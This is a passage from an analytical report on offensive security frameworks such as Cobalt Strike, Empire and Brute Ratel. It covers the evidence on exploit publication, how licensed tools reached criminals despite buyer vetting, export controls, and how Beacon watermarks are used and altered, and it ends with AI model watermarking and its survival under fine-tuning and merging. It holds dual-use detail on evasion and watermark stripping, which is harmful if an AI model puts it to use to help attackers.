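Cyentia also checked whether early exploits help defenders by prompting organisations to fix flaws sooner. Organisations took longer to fix flaws whose exploits came first, averaging 63 days compared with 53 for the others. Detection signatures also tended to arrive later for flaws with early exploits, perhaps because an unannounced release disrupts the usual cooperation between researchers and software makers.

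Cyentia found that, among flaws that were attacked, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, those with public exploit code had nearly 30 times as much attack activity. Cyentia concluded that publishing exploits before patches, and perhaps publishing them at all, helps attackers more than defenders.

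The finding about timing is fairly persuasive, but the 15-fold figure almost certainly overstates the effect of publication. Researchers tend to write exploits for widely used software and for flaws that are practical to attack, and criminals want the same flaws. In some cases, people may also publish an exploit because attacks have already begun. Cyentia tested whether early publication merely led to early detection and found little sign of it, but did not compare flaws that were otherwise equally attractive.

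A before-and-after comparison avoids part of this problem, since the flaw stays the same. The first volume of Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* reports that detected attacks increase five-fold when exploit code comes out. Publicity about a flaw often peaks at the same time, so the code may not have caused all of that increase either.

In Volume 7, 6.5% of the flaws had public exploit code, attackers were detected using 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attacks were detected on about one in five flaws with public code, compared with roughly one in 40 of the rest. But about two-thirds of the flaws that attackers were detected using had no known public exploit.

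Most flaws that attackers use are also tried against few organisations. Volume 6 followed 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had used. Within six months of publication, three-quarters of them had each been detected in attacks on fewer than one in 11,000 organisations, and only about 6% had reached one in 100. Public code may therefore matter most by making rare attacks common. All of these figures count attempts that sensors detected, not successful break-ins, and they include attempts against organisations that didn't run the vulnerable software.

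Sam Ransbotham of Boston College studied the question by comparing attacks on open-source software, where attackers can read the code that contains the flaw, with attacks on proprietary software. According to LinuxInsider's *FOSS*, he analysed 400 million intrusion detection alerts generated over two years at 960 clients of SecureWorks. Attacks on open-source flaws began about three days sooner, and their overall penetration was roughly 50% higher.

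Dave Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, objected that a single widely attacked flaw in WordPress, the website software, could skew the study's result. He also pointed out that Microsoft releases patches in bundles, and an attacker needs an exploit for only one flaw in each bundle. Open-source projects release fixes one at a time, which would make their flaws look more heavily attacked. Aitel ran Immunity, a company that sold exploits to penetration testers, and he didn't supply a better analysis. His objections are still reasonable, and the study also concerns open-source code more than published attack code.

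Ransbotham also found that attacks came sooner and spread further once a detection signature was available, and he suggested that attackers were working backwards from the signature to the flaw. If so, Bejtlich's proposal to publish detection advice with every tool would also help attackers.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that the discoverer announced to everyone at once with flaws that the discoverer first reported privately and the public learned of later. Immediate announcement made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, particularly when defenders had many other flaws to deal with. It did not change the total number of attacks, because the attacks also ended sooner. An earlier paper on the same firm's clients, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*,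 found a slight decrease in the total.

Ransbotham and Mitra, in a summary for LSE Business Review, interpret the early end of the attacks as a sign that defenders acted faster. Kenna's data on actual repairs suggest the opposite, although they concern exploit code rather than announcements. Attackers might also stop early because they have already reached most of the machines they can.

Attackers can learn about a flaw even when its exploit is kept private, because the patch shows where to look. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attacks spiked after a patch was released for a previously unknown flaw, then gradually declined.

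The findings of a 15-fold increase and of no increase conflict less than they seem to. Kenna compared flaws with public exploits to flaws without them, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of disclosing a flaw. Both studies found that early release brings earlier attacks, but the evidence that it brings more attacks is much weaker.

### What happened when Empire's developers stopped

Exploits mostly help attackers get in, so none of this evidence measures what a framework adds once they are inside. The retirement of PowerShell Empire comes closer to measuring that. Its developers ended the project on 31 July 2019. One of them, Chris Ross, said they had wanted to show what an intruder could do with PowerShell and to make defenders aware of it. He said they had achieved that goal, in a statement quoted by Cyber Security News.

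Empire's original developers stopped maintaining it, but the code stayed online, and according to G5 Cyber Security's *Resurrected PowerShell Empire Framework Converted to Python 3*, people had already made more than 1,500 copies of the project that they could develop themselves. This was far from an ideal experiment, in which Empire would have disappeared while everything else stayed the same, and researchers could have watched whether its users attacked less or changed tools.

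Some legitimate users had also begun to leave Empire because Microsoft had added better logging and malware scanning to PowerShell. SpecterOps' *Introducing SharpSploit* (2018), published nearly a year before the retirement, describes red teams moving their tools to another programming language, C#. A fall in Empire's use after July 2019 could therefore reflect better defences as easily as the loss of its developers.

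Other testers wanted the tool back, and BC Security, a small security firm, released Empire 3.0 in December 2019. One reason was that Empire depended on an old version of the Python programming language that was about to lose support, and Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, needed a newer version. BC Security also argued that clients learn most when testers imitate the attacks those clients are likely to face, even if PowerShell was no longer the best way to avoid detection.

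In the new version, BC Security improved Empire as well as keeping it running. It removed a bug that had made several of Empire's functions easy for Windows Defender to catch, and said that this alone "greatly restored the effectiveness of Empire". It also changed a network traffic pattern that defenders used to recognise Empire's servers, and added a version of Mimikatz that worked on recent releases of Windows 10.

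Those changes undid part of the benefit defenders had gained from the original publication. Researchers had been able to study Empire, and *Disrupting the Empire* (2018), a paper on the SANS site, describes traces a company could use to detect it on its network. Such work becomes less useful whenever someone updates the tool. Bejtlich asked why BC Security was improving a framework that the company itself said state groups and malware authors would keep using.

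Later, BC Security gave sponsors and Kali users new versions of Empire 30 days before everyone else. This helped pay for development, but it can't have stopped many attackers from getting the new versions early, because Kali is free to download.

Attackers kept using Empire after its retirement. The Stack's *5 key takeaways from FireEye Mandiant's 2021 M-Trends threat report* lists it among the five malware families that Mandiant saw most often in 2020. A year later, The Cyber Post's summary of Mandiant's next report named Beacon, the Sunburst backdoor, Metasploit and SystemBC as leading tools and did not mention Empire. Empire's use may have declined, but Beacon was far ahead of the rest, and a few cases could change the order below it.

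Data on command-and-control servers don't show whether publishing tools caused more attacks or changed which tools attackers used. Recorded Future (2022) saw more use of Mythic, Covenant and Sliver in 2021, while use of most other frameworks stayed near its 2020 level. It could not say how many of the servers belonged to criminals and how many to penetration testers, and some of the growth it recorded came from its improved detection. Unit 42 continued to treat Empire as a threat because at least one organisation was maintaining a version.

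The Empire case is therefore good evidence that developers can't withdraw a free tool by abandoning it. But attackers never lost access to Empire, so we can infer little from the case about what they would have done without it.

### How much of the abuse was uplift?

Publishing an exploit often seems to give attackers a head start of days to months and let an attack reach more organisations. It may also increase the total number of attacks, but probably by much less than the raw difference between flaws with and without public exploit code. Even if the total stays the same, a head start helps attackers, because an organisation that would have patched in the second month can lose its data in the first.

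Probably only a minority of the intrusions that used frameworks would not have happened without them. The groups that used Empire often had other public tools, and organised criminals could have paid programmers to write an implant. Much of the remaining benefit to attackers would have been saved time and money. No existing data can show what percentage of these intrusions depended on the frameworks.

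The answer also depends on how many tools we imagine were never published. If RalfHacker had never published AdaptixC2 in 2024, attackers could still have downloaded Sliver or Havoc, so that one release probably helped them little. If nobody had ever published a framework, every gang would have had to build, buy or steal one. A developer can therefore be right that one more release changes little, while Bejtlich is right that publishing frameworks in general saves attackers a great deal of work.

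## How did licensed frameworks reach attackers despite vetting?

Sellers checked their buyers, but most attackers apparently never tried to buy. They used cracked copies that other people passed on, and some got hold of a customer's copy or a version that somebody had rebuilt from scratch. A few of the best-organised criminals bought licences through companies that looked legitimate. Vetting still left many attackers with older versions, and those who wanted a current one had to pay extra or deceive somebody.

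### What sellers required

Raphael Mudge's company, Strategic Cyber, screened every sale and trial request for Cobalt Strike, partly by checking whether the organisation had a plausible use for it. Mudge describes a trial request from a detective in a small-town police department, sent from a government email address. He had no doubts about who or where the department was, but he couldn't see why it would need Cobalt Strike, so he refused. A few days later he received an oddly written reply from the same account, under the name "Minolta Copier". He concluded that an intruder was using the email address of the department's printer, and he rang the police to warn them.

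Fortra, the current owner, has kept the same approach. It looks for "signs of subterfuge" in every order and trial request, and considers the buyer's location and intended use. It checks foreign orders against US government lists of prohibited parties and reports all export sales to the government. Buyers must accept ethical-use terms in the licence agreement, and some must also sign a more specific statement of permitted uses.

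Trials were a particular risk because the user paid nothing and ran the program on their own machine. From version 3.0, the trial edition of Cobalt Strike was deliberately made easier to detect, with features such as a harmless test string that antivirus programs recognise. Mudge later removed the encryption from the trial's traffic, so anyone watching the network could read the operator's commands. Prospective customers could still evaluate the product in a lab, but an intruder who used the trial unmodified was likely to trigger security alerts.

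Brute Ratel's checks seem to have been lighter. IT World Canada reported that in 2022 a buyer had to verify a business email address before receiving a licence. That is weak evidence of a real business, since anyone can register a domain name and set up an email address on it.

The strictest published rules belong to Nighthawk, which the British security firm MDSec built for its own red team and decided to sell in 2021. MDSec's *Nighthawk* describes them:

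- **Location:** Nighthawk needs a UK export licence. MDSec holds general licences for the European Union, the United States and a few other countries, such as Japan and Australia. It could apply for permission to sell elsewhere but has chosen not to.
- **Ownership and use:** The company asks who ultimately owns the buyer, where the users are and what they intend to do. It asks about owners because it expects criminals to try shell companies and resellers.
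- **Size:** A customer must buy at least three licences, which rules out individuals, contractors and the smallest firms.
- **Trials:** MDSec doesn't let anyone try the product on their own machines. Most prospective customers get a two-hour online demonstration, and the few who insist on using it get access to an isolated laboratory that MDSec runs.
- **Downloads:** Each user logs in to a protected website with their own account, so MDSec knows who has downloaded a copy.

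MDSec has turned away many more enquiries than it has accepted, which it attributes to its limits on location. Most of the people it refused may have been honest testers in the wrong country, so the high refusal rate is not good evidence that it detects attackers. People also criticised the three-licence minimum on social media. Vetting of this kind keeps a tool from some defenders as well as from attackers, and those defenders tend to be the small ones.

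### Cracked trials and old versions

Cobalt Strike's early controls failed to protect its trial version. According to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*, Strategic Cyber distributed the product carefully from 2012, but somebody cracked the trial, which was available for immediate download, and unauthorised copies began to appear on dark web markets. Recorded Future gives no date for the first crack. By late 2019, according to the blog post *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running clearly cracked versions. The post gives no count, but its claim fits the later evidence.

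Cobalt Strike's seller expected some abuse, and said in a March 2021 reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the product would "inevitably" be misappropriated "occasionally" (Cobalt Strike, 2021). This considerably understated the problem, since Proofpoint's count of attacks using Cobalt Strike had more than doubled in the previous year. Cracked copies were also used in serious attacks, including, according to Microsoft, those on Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica.

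A cracked copy does not receive updates from the seller. In August 2021 the security company SentinelOne disclosed a flaw that let an outsider knock a Cobalt Strike server offline. Licensed users could install a patch at once. Schneier on Security's *Cobalt Strike Vulnerability Affects Botnet Servers* (2021) pointed out that the patch would take a while to reach pirated copies, so in the meantime defenders could disrupt criminals' servers without affecting customers who had installed it.

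Pirated copies had lagged official releases by years, but the gap narrowed. Sophos found that the code of version 4.7 had been circulating on file-sharing sites since autumn 2022. By spring 2023 criminals were selling later versions, and many older ones were free. Copyright complaints had removed some of the more public postings, but attackers could easily find others.

### The Cobalt Strike code on GitHub

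At the end of October 2020, somebody posted what appeared to be Cobalt Strike's source code on GitHub. By the time SiliconANGLE (2020) reported it 12 days later, other users had copied it 172 times. Bleeping Computer, a technology news site, judged that somebody had reconstructed the code from the finished program, rather than obtaining the original source, and had removed the licence check. Defenders still worried, because other people could now modify the code and build their own versions.

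According to Security Affairs' *The alleged decompiled source code of Cobalt Strike toolkit leaked online*, the leaked code came from Cobalt Strike 4.0, which had gone on sale on 5 December 2019. That version was nearly 11 months old when the code appeared online.

Thomas, in *Cracked Brute Ratel C4 framework proliferates across the cybercriminal underground*, says that this leak made it easier for criminals to get Cobalt Strike for free, and that ransomware gangs and state groups adopted it widely afterwards. But the leak is hard to treat as the main cause of the rise Proofpoint measured between 2019 and 2020, because the code was public for only the last two months of that period. If most servers were already running cracked copies in 2019, the leak made a common tool somewhat easier to get and alter.

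### Buying through somebody else

In 2021 the Conti gang spent months and $60,000 getting a valid Cobalt Strike licence. According to Krebs on Security (2022), which reconstructed the purchase from the gang's leaked chats, about $30,000 appears to have paid for the licence, and the rest went to a legitimate company that secretly bought it for Conti. The licence alone cost more than eight times the $3,500 annual list price, so it presumably covered several users.

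Conti's attackers could already use cracked copies, so the gang most likely paid to get the current version and its updates. The price was also trivial for Conti. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency analysis firm, estimated the gang's 2021 revenue at $180 million or more, about 3,000 times what it spent on the purchase.

The gang had already tried something similar in May 2020, when it attempted to buy a licence for Sophos's antivirus software through a fictitious company to test its malware against the product. Sophos's *Countermeasures and observability key to defending against attackers* says that Conti had first signed up for a free trial. Unlike MDSec, Sophos doesn't try to block such trials, because blocking them might shut out real customers and because it learns from what the criminals test. That policy makes sense for a defensive product, whose seller gains from watching an attacker use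 it, but the seller of an implant running on somebody else's server sees much less.

After Conti broke up, former members turned to Brute Ratel. SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* reports that, according to Vitali Kremez, head of the security firm AdvIntel, they had set up fake US companies to pass the licence checks. Thomas suggests that attackers were looking for a less familiar tool because security products had become good at spotting Cobalt Strike.

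Conti's two methods of buying differ in how easily a seller could detect them. A fake company has no history, and a seller who asks about its owners, staff and previous work has a reasonable chance of finding that out. Conti's intermediary for Cobalt Strike was a real business. Its documents would have been genuine and its stated use could have been plausible, so the only deception was about who would end up with the software. Even MDSec's questions about ownership might not have uncovered that.

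### When a customer's copy gets out

Brute Ratel leaked twice in 2022. The first leak came to light after somebody in Sri Lanka uploaded a suspicious file on 19 May to VirusTotal, a website that checked it with 56 antivirus products. None of them flagged it. Unit 42's *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal* found that the file, disguised as a job applicant's CV, installed Brute Ratel. The file's packaging resembled that of APT29, a Russian state group, but Unit 42 did not think this was enough to identify the attackers.

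Nayak, Brute Ratel's developer, said that a disgruntled employee at a customer had leaked the licence. According to SOCRadar, Nayak later revoked it. The attackers had assembled their file on 17 May, the day Nayak released version 1.0. The matching dates don't establish which version they had, but anyone with a valid licence would not have needed to wait for a cracked copy.

Nayak lost that control a few months later. On 13 September 2022 someone uploaded a complete copy of version 1.2.2 to VirusTotal, where security researchers can download files. Nayak accused MDSec, whose Nighthawk competes with his product. BushidoToken's *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (2022) calls the accusation unfounded and disproven, and says nobody knows who uploaded the copy. According to Nayak, a Russian-speaking group called Molecules then cracked it. The cracked version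 needed no licence, so revoking licences had no effect on it. It passed through private chat groups and was on several of the largest criminal forums by the end of the month.

Brute Ratel did not replace Cobalt Strike after this, although many people had expected it to. Between September 2022 and March 2023, Sophos found fewer than 20 unique detections of Brute Ratel on customers' machines, excluding security tests, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. Sophos offers several explanations. Criminals complained about the interface and already had free copies of Cobalt Strike. The upload to VirusTotal also gave security companies a full copy to study, and they quickly improved their detection. This made Brute Ratel much less attractive to attackers, who had wanted it mainly because antivirus programs missed it.

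Sophos may have missed some use, since its products block many attacks before anyone identifies the tool involved. Brute Ratel also remained in use. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intruder who used it alongside Cobalt Strike and kept intermittent access to a network for nearly two months.

The fastest well-dated leak involved Shellter Elite, a commercial program that disguises other software, including implants, from antivirus products. Although it is not a full framework, its makers sell to the same customers and face the same problem. They limited sales by country and vetted the organisations that wanted to buy. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Leaked Shellter Tool* (2025), they said these controls had prevented any such incident since February 2023.

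Shellter Elite 11.0 came out on 16 April 2025. *Taking SHELLTER*, by Elastic Security Labs, reports that criminals were using it before the end of the month to hide infostealers, which collect passwords and other data from victims' machines. The earliest dated sample the report lists is from 27 April. A screenshot from 16 May shows Shellter Elite for sale on a forum. All the listed samples had the same licence expiry time, to the fraction of a second, which suggests that they came from a single copy. The licence's expiry date was 17 April 2026, so if it ran for one year, the customer received it the day after release.

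The makers confirmed that a recent buyer's copy had leaked. They realised something was wrong when Elastic began detecting files made with their product, and they postponed their next version to add a fix. But they could not identify the customer until Elastic gave them samples, according to SecurityWeek, and they complained that Elastic should have told them earlier. MDSec, another seller, invites security companies to ask whether an apparent attack is a genuine test, whereas Strategic Cyber's policy was not to release records or analyse incidents for private companies without a formal legal request. That policy protected customers' privacy, but outside investigators who reported a suspicious copy would usually receive no information in return.

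### Rebuilding the program

Attackers can also reproduce a licensed tool's capabilities without obtaining the tool. In August 2021, researchers at Intezer found an implant for Linux and Windows that behaved like Cobalt Strike's Beacon but had been written from scratch. *Vermilion Strike* (Mechtinger, 2021) reports that no security product detected the Linux version, and that the victims included telecommunications companies, government bodies and financial firms. Cobalt Strike had no official Linux implant at the time, so the attackers had a capability that licensed customers could not buy.

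Geacon, a version of Beacon rewritten in the Go programming language, took longer to reach attackers. According to Quorum Cyber, it had existed for about four years before they began using it against Apple computers. They did so after an anonymous Chinese developer released two new versions in October 2022. Dark Reading's *Attackers Target macOS With 'Geacon' Cobalt Strike Tool* says that one was public and the other was private, probably for sale, with extra features for avoiding antivirus programs. Some of the Geacon files that SentinelOne examined probably came from legitimate tests.

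Some developers have extended Beacon instead of replacing it. Between September and December 2024, Japan's incident-response centre, JPCERT/CC, confirmed attacks that used CrossC2, an unofficial add-on that produces a Beacon for Linux. The attackers used it together with Cobalt Strike itself and a loader they had written (*CrossC2 Expanding Cobalt Strike Beacon to Cross-Platform Attacks*, 2025).

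Vetting buyers cannot stop a developer from imitating a framework. The developer needs to know what the original does and how it communicates, and years of published analysis supply much of that information. Some of a tool's methods can become public even if the tool itself never leaks. When Proofpoint published an analysis of Nighthawk, MDSec complained that Proofpoint had documented evasion techniques that attackers would now copy. Elastic similarly expected skilled groups to study the leaked Shellter samples and add features from them to their own tools.

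### How long each route took

The time from a product's first sale to its first known use by attackers suggests how long its controls held, and the age of the version they used shows how far behind paying customers they were.

| Case | Who got it | Time since the product went on sale | Age of the version | Updates from the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike, cracked trials and old versions | Buyers and users of criminal forums | 7 years at most (common by 2019) | Varied | No |
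| Cobalt Strike 4.0 code on GitHub, October 2020 | Anyone | About 8 years | Nearly 11 months | No |
| Cobalt Strike licence bought through an intermediary, 2021 | Conti | About 9 years | Current | Yes, while the licence was valid |
| Brute Ratel licences bought through fake companies, by 2022 | Former Conti members | Less than 2 years | Current | Yes, until revoked |
| Brute Ratel licence leaked by an employee, by May 2022 | Unidentified; APT29 suspected | About 17 months | Unknown | Possible until revoked |
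| Brute Ratel 1.2.2, uploaded and cracked, September 2022 | Users of criminal forums | About 21 months | Less than 4 months | No |
| Shellter Elite 11.0, April 2025 | Criminals spreading infostealers | About 26 months | 11 days or less | None known |
| Vermilion Strike, found August 2021 | Unidentified | Nearly 9 years after Beacon | Not applicable | No |
| Geacon, used in attacks from late 2022 | Unidentified | About 10 years after Cobalt Strike | Not applicable | No, but outside developers released new versions |

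The figure for Brute Ratel 1.2.2 is an upper limit because that version came out after version 1.0, which was released in May 2022. The 26 months for Shellter start from the launch of its Pro Plus edition in February 2023.

The version ages fall from 11 months to 11 days between 2020 and 2025, but three leaks of three different products are too few to establish a trend. At least part of the drop comes from the difference in route. The Cobalt Strike code had to pass through somebody who could reconstruct and alter it, while Shellter's customer had a working copy from the start. All the intervals also depend on when somebody noticed, so a state group that quietly used a stolen licence for years would not appear in the table.

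### What vetting achieved

Nobody can count the attackers who gave up after a vendor refused them. The printer case shows that screening stopped at least one impostor. MDSec, which sells Nighthawk, reported that it had seen no abuse of the product, but it made that report soon after sales began. The lack of reported abuse might reflect strict vetting, or Nighthawk might just have had few customers and therefore fewer copies that could reach attackers.

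Vetting's clearest effect was to leave attackers with worse copies. Those with a cracked copy usually had an older version without support, and had to wait for someone to crack the next one. Sophos thought Nayak's countermeasures may have prevented further cracks of Brute Ratel after the 2022 leak, so that only criminals who could hide behind a front company could get newer versions. A delay of a few months helps defenders when the product's advantage is that antivirus programs can't yet recognise it. It matters much less for functions such as moving between machines or letting a team share a server, which an old version does almost as well.

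Vetting also raised the price attackers paid, but only while no good cracked copy was available. Conti paid double for Cobalt Strike, an extra $30,000. Sophos found a recent version of Brute Ratel on criminal markets for $4,000, which was $1,000 more than the developer charged. Markups of this size won't deter a ransomware gang, but they may deter someone who hasn't yet made money from crime.

The attackers who could buy a current version were those with money, patience and a convincing company. They were also the most capable attackers, which is nearly the opposite of what a seller would want. Vetting reduced the help that novices got from these frameworks more than the help that competent groups got, and novices were probably not the main beneficiaries.

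Free tools further limited the benefit of vetting. Sophos detected Meterpreter, Metasploit's implant, far more often than Cobalt Strike, and in some months it detected Sliver about as often as Cobalt Strike. If MDSec refused to sell Nighthawk to an attacker, the attacker could download Metasploit or Sliver the same day. Vetting therefore denied that attacker only Nighthawk's advantages over the best free alternative, mostly better evasion.

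A controlled sale did leave the seller with useful evidence, including a customer list and marks in the software that could help trace a leak, as well as legal rights over unauthorised copies. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes how Fortra later relied on such rights when it and Microsoft went to court over servers running cracked versions.

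### Export controls and laws against possessing tools

Governments have added legal limits to those set by sellers. US export rules cover software that delivers or controls "intrusion software", a category that includes many exploits and implants. According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), exporters generally need a licence to supply government bodies in a long list of countries, including those of most concern to the United States. They can sell to most private buyers elsewhere without applying for a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

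Many penetration testing products, including Cobalt Strike, fall under older encryption rules because they encrypt their traffic. Cobalt Strike's seller tells prospective users on its purchase page that the US government requires it to vet them. The law at least gives sellers a reason to keep checking buyers when doing so loses them sales.

However, the rules do not apply to published software. Rapid7's *Notice of U.S. Export Controls for Restricted Products* lists Metasploit Pro and Metasploit Community Edition, but anyone in the world can download the open-source Metasploit Framework. Export controls therefore restrict tools whose sellers already check their customers and exempt tools that anyone can download unchecked. The exemption is reasonable, because a rule against publishing attack code would also restrict much security research, but it means that the controls cannot keep a capability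 from a foreign group once a free published tool provides it.

Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping the routes attackers took. A sale by a US company to a US customer is not normally an export, so an attacker who buys through a fake US company avoids the controls. Fortra says it assesses the risk of every order, but it describes checking customers against government blacklists as part of its screening of export orders. Cracked and leaked copies cross borders without anyone applying for a licence. The controls may have stopped some direct sales to hostile governments, but no public figures show how many, and those governments could use Metasploit or a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike instead.

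Other laws apply to the person who has the tool. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since 2007, makes it a crime to prepare for certain computer offences by producing, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. The maximum sentence, originally one year in prison, is now two. Security professionals feared that the law would make their ordinary tools illegal. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law covers only programs whose developer created or altered them with criminal use in mind, not every program suitable for crime. It also ruled that a tester who uses a dual-purpose tool with the system owner's permission does not commit the offence.

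This reading protects penetration testers, but it also means section 202c does little to keep frameworks from attackers, because Metasploit and Cobalt Strike were built for testing. A cracked copy is a harder case, since whoever altered it may have intended criminal use, though a prosecutor would still have to prove that. The law can be useful after an arrest, when investigators find tools and plans but can't yet prove a break-in. It doesn't delay anyone who downloads a program from abroad, and it adds little risk for ransomware gangs that already face much longer sentences for extortion and work from countries that won't extradite them.

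The law did affect some people who were trying to obey it. The lead developer of KisMAC, a free program for testing wireless networks, left the project in 2007 because of section 202c. Another developer took over, and the program remained available.

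## Could watermarks show who was misusing a copy?

Watermarks seldom showed who was misusing a copy. Cobalt Strike puts a number in every implant it makes, and its seller can match that number to a customer's licence. But most attackers used cracked copies, and whoever cracked the program had usually changed the number. Investigators still used the number to tell criminals from penetration testers and to link attacks. A similar mark in an open-weight AI model can't show who is misusing the model, because everyone who downloads it gets the same file.

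### The number in each Beacon

Cobalt Strike's watermark dates from version 3.9, when the licensed program began to need an authorization file to start. According to the announcement of that version, the file contains the licence's expiry date and a customer ID, and the program copies the ID into every Beacon and stager. Analysts usually call this ID the watermark. It is four bytes long, enough for about 4.3 billion values. In a stager it is the last four bytes, so anyone who captures one can read the ID without the seller's help.

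Only the seller knows which customer a watermark ID belongs to. Cobalt Strike's *License Authorization Files* explains that trial copies have an ID of 0, and that licensed customers receive a new file with a new ID every time they run the update program. A firm with ten servers can have ten IDs, which helps testers who don't want outsiders to link their servers to each other. Beacon, the implant, doesn't send the ID over the network, so investigators need a copy of Beacon to find it. Cobalt Strike contacts its maker only to fetch updates.

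If nobody has altered the program, the watermark shows which authorization file the attacker's server was using, but not who was operating the server. Conti bought a licence through an intermediary, so the watermark in a Beacon from that licence would have led the seller to the intermediary. In a cracked copy, the watermark is whatever number the person who altered the program chose, and it could belong to an innocent customer.

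### What researchers found in collected Beacons

In 2022, NCC Group, the British security company that owns Fox-IT, published data on 128,340 Beacons it had collected from more than 24,000 servers between July 2018 and February 2022 (Hu, 2022, *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*). Its researchers scanned the internet for Cobalt Strike servers and downloaded the Beacon implant from each one that served it.

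Hu found that cracked copies usually have a fixed watermark, so unrelated attackers who use the same cracked version can have the same watermark. He listed the 50 most common watermarks and judged that a Beacon with any of them was "most likely malicious". This matched NCC Group's investigations, in which Beacons from break-ins had watermarks the company already associated with attackers.

The collection leaves out well-hidden servers and Beacons too heavily customised to read. It therefore misses both careful attackers and careful testers, so the list works best for identifying people who took few precautions.

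Didier Stevens, a security researcher who writes a free program for analysing Beacons, used a simpler method. For *1768.py Version 0.0.7* (Stevens, 2021), he collected a month of watermarks from two public sources and kept those that appeared at more than one internet address. One watermark, 1873433027, appeared at 18 addresses with 15 different public keys. Each new installation normally generates its own key, so about 15 separate installations were probably sharing one licence number. A single firm running tests is unlikely to explain this, particularly since updating each installation would have given it a different number.

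Stevens reasoned that a number seen many times probably belongs to criminals, while a number seen once might belong to a red team. A number seen only twice is much weaker evidence of criminal use, because a legitimate firm can copy one installation to a second server. He accepted that some legitimate numbers might be on his list. His program could also generate search rules for a chosen watermark, so an analyst who found a number in one case could look for it in others. He had added this feature in *1768.py Version 0.0.4* (Stevens, 2020).

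### Tracing a leak, linking attacks and deterring misuse

A watermark can trace the customer whose copy leaked, link attacks to each other, and deter misuse. Cobalt Strike's watermark was most useful for linking attacks.

Watermarks are most useful for linking attacks when they are rare. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity*, from the security company Hunt, describes a group of servers with domain names that imitated well-known brands and a watermark that appeared at only five other internet addresses. With so few servers, it is reasonable to guess that one operator ran them all, although Hunt cautions that watermarks are easy to fake and that leaked copies spread. A watermark from a popular cracked copy is good evidence that a Beacon is criminal, but it does little to show that two attacks came from the same attacker.

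In April 2026 another security company, Silent Push, traced one ransomware affiliate over about three years and across four groups (LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and The Gentlemen), partly through two watermarks, in *No Place to Hide*. Silent Push had flagged a Cobalt Strike server on 8 February 2026, about two and a half months before the security company Check Point published its account of an intrusion that used the server and ended in The Gentlemen's ransomware.

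That early warning is good evidence that Silent Push can find criminal servers. Silent Push's claim to have identified "the individual behind the keyboard" is harder to accept, because several people can share a copy of the software and the company sells this kind of tracking. Even if the link is correct, it gives investigators a consistent label for the affiliate, not a name. Gen Digital's *Decoding Cobalt Strike* urges similar caution, because many customer IDs in circulation come from cracked or leaked versions.

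Tracing a leak requires the seller's records and a watermark that nobody has changed. When the seller surveyed Cobalt Strike servers on the internet, it recorded their authorization IDs and whether each copy was a trial, licensed or altered.

It also seems to have hidden a second watermark. Hu noticed that the spaces at the ends of lines in the program's release notes differed between installations. Beacon contained a hash of this file, a short value calculated from its contents that would change if even one space did. Somebody who changed the obvious number might have missed the hash. But the hash was blank or missing in some pirated Beacons, so at least some of the people who altered the program had probably found it.

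None of these studies names a customer. The makers of Shellter Elite did trace their leak, but the leaked copy had come straight from a buyer. Tracing is much harder when attackers use a cracked copy.

Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to measure, because a customer who guards a copy more carefully leaves no evidence. The watermark may have made customers more careful, but it didn't drive criminals away from the product. An attacker with a cracked copy had little reason to fear a number that led to somebody else. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike still accounts for more than half of the command-and-control servers that the company linked to offensive tools in 2025, compared with about two-thirds in 2024. Some of those servers belonged to legitimate testers, and the share fell partly because Recorded Future was tracking more tools.

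### How researchers mark and recognise AI models

Researchers can recognise an AI model or its work through watermarks in its output, fingerprints planted in its weights, or tests of whether one model derives from another.

An output watermark is a statistical pattern in the text that a model writes. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into a green group and a red group, and the model chooses green tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. If a quarter of the tokens are green, 200 tokens of unmarked text will contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. Only about 1% of unmarked texts of that length would contain 65 or more, so a detector that has the key can treat a text with that many as marked.

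The developer of a closed model can add this pattern as the model writes. Users of an open-weight model control how it generates text, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights. One method, distillation, trains the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. Another, GaussMark, makes small, secret changes directly to some of the weights, and its detector checks whether a text shows their influence.

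A developer plants a fingerprint by training the model to give a prearranged answer to a secret question. Anyone checking for it must be able to question the suspect model. A derivation test compares the weights or internal activity of two models. It usually needs nothing planted in advance, but it generally requires a copy of both models.

After an attack, investigators may have a phishing email or a malicious script, but they rarely have the model that helped write it. An output watermark is therefore the closest equivalent to the number in a captured Beacon. It can help only if the attacker leaves behind enough text that the model wrote. If the model only explained an error message or suggested a target, the victim's network will contain nothing to test.

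### What survives fine-tuning, merging and compression

A watermark in an open-weight model has to survive ordinary changes to the model as well as deliberate attempts to erase the mark. People routinely fine-tune these models (train them further on new examples), merge them by combining the weights of two or more versions, and compress them by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of the weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

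Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested output watermarks built into the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. After each change to the model, they had it write 100 passages and counted how many the detector recognised as watermarked. They set the detector to raise a false alarm on 5% of unmarked texts.

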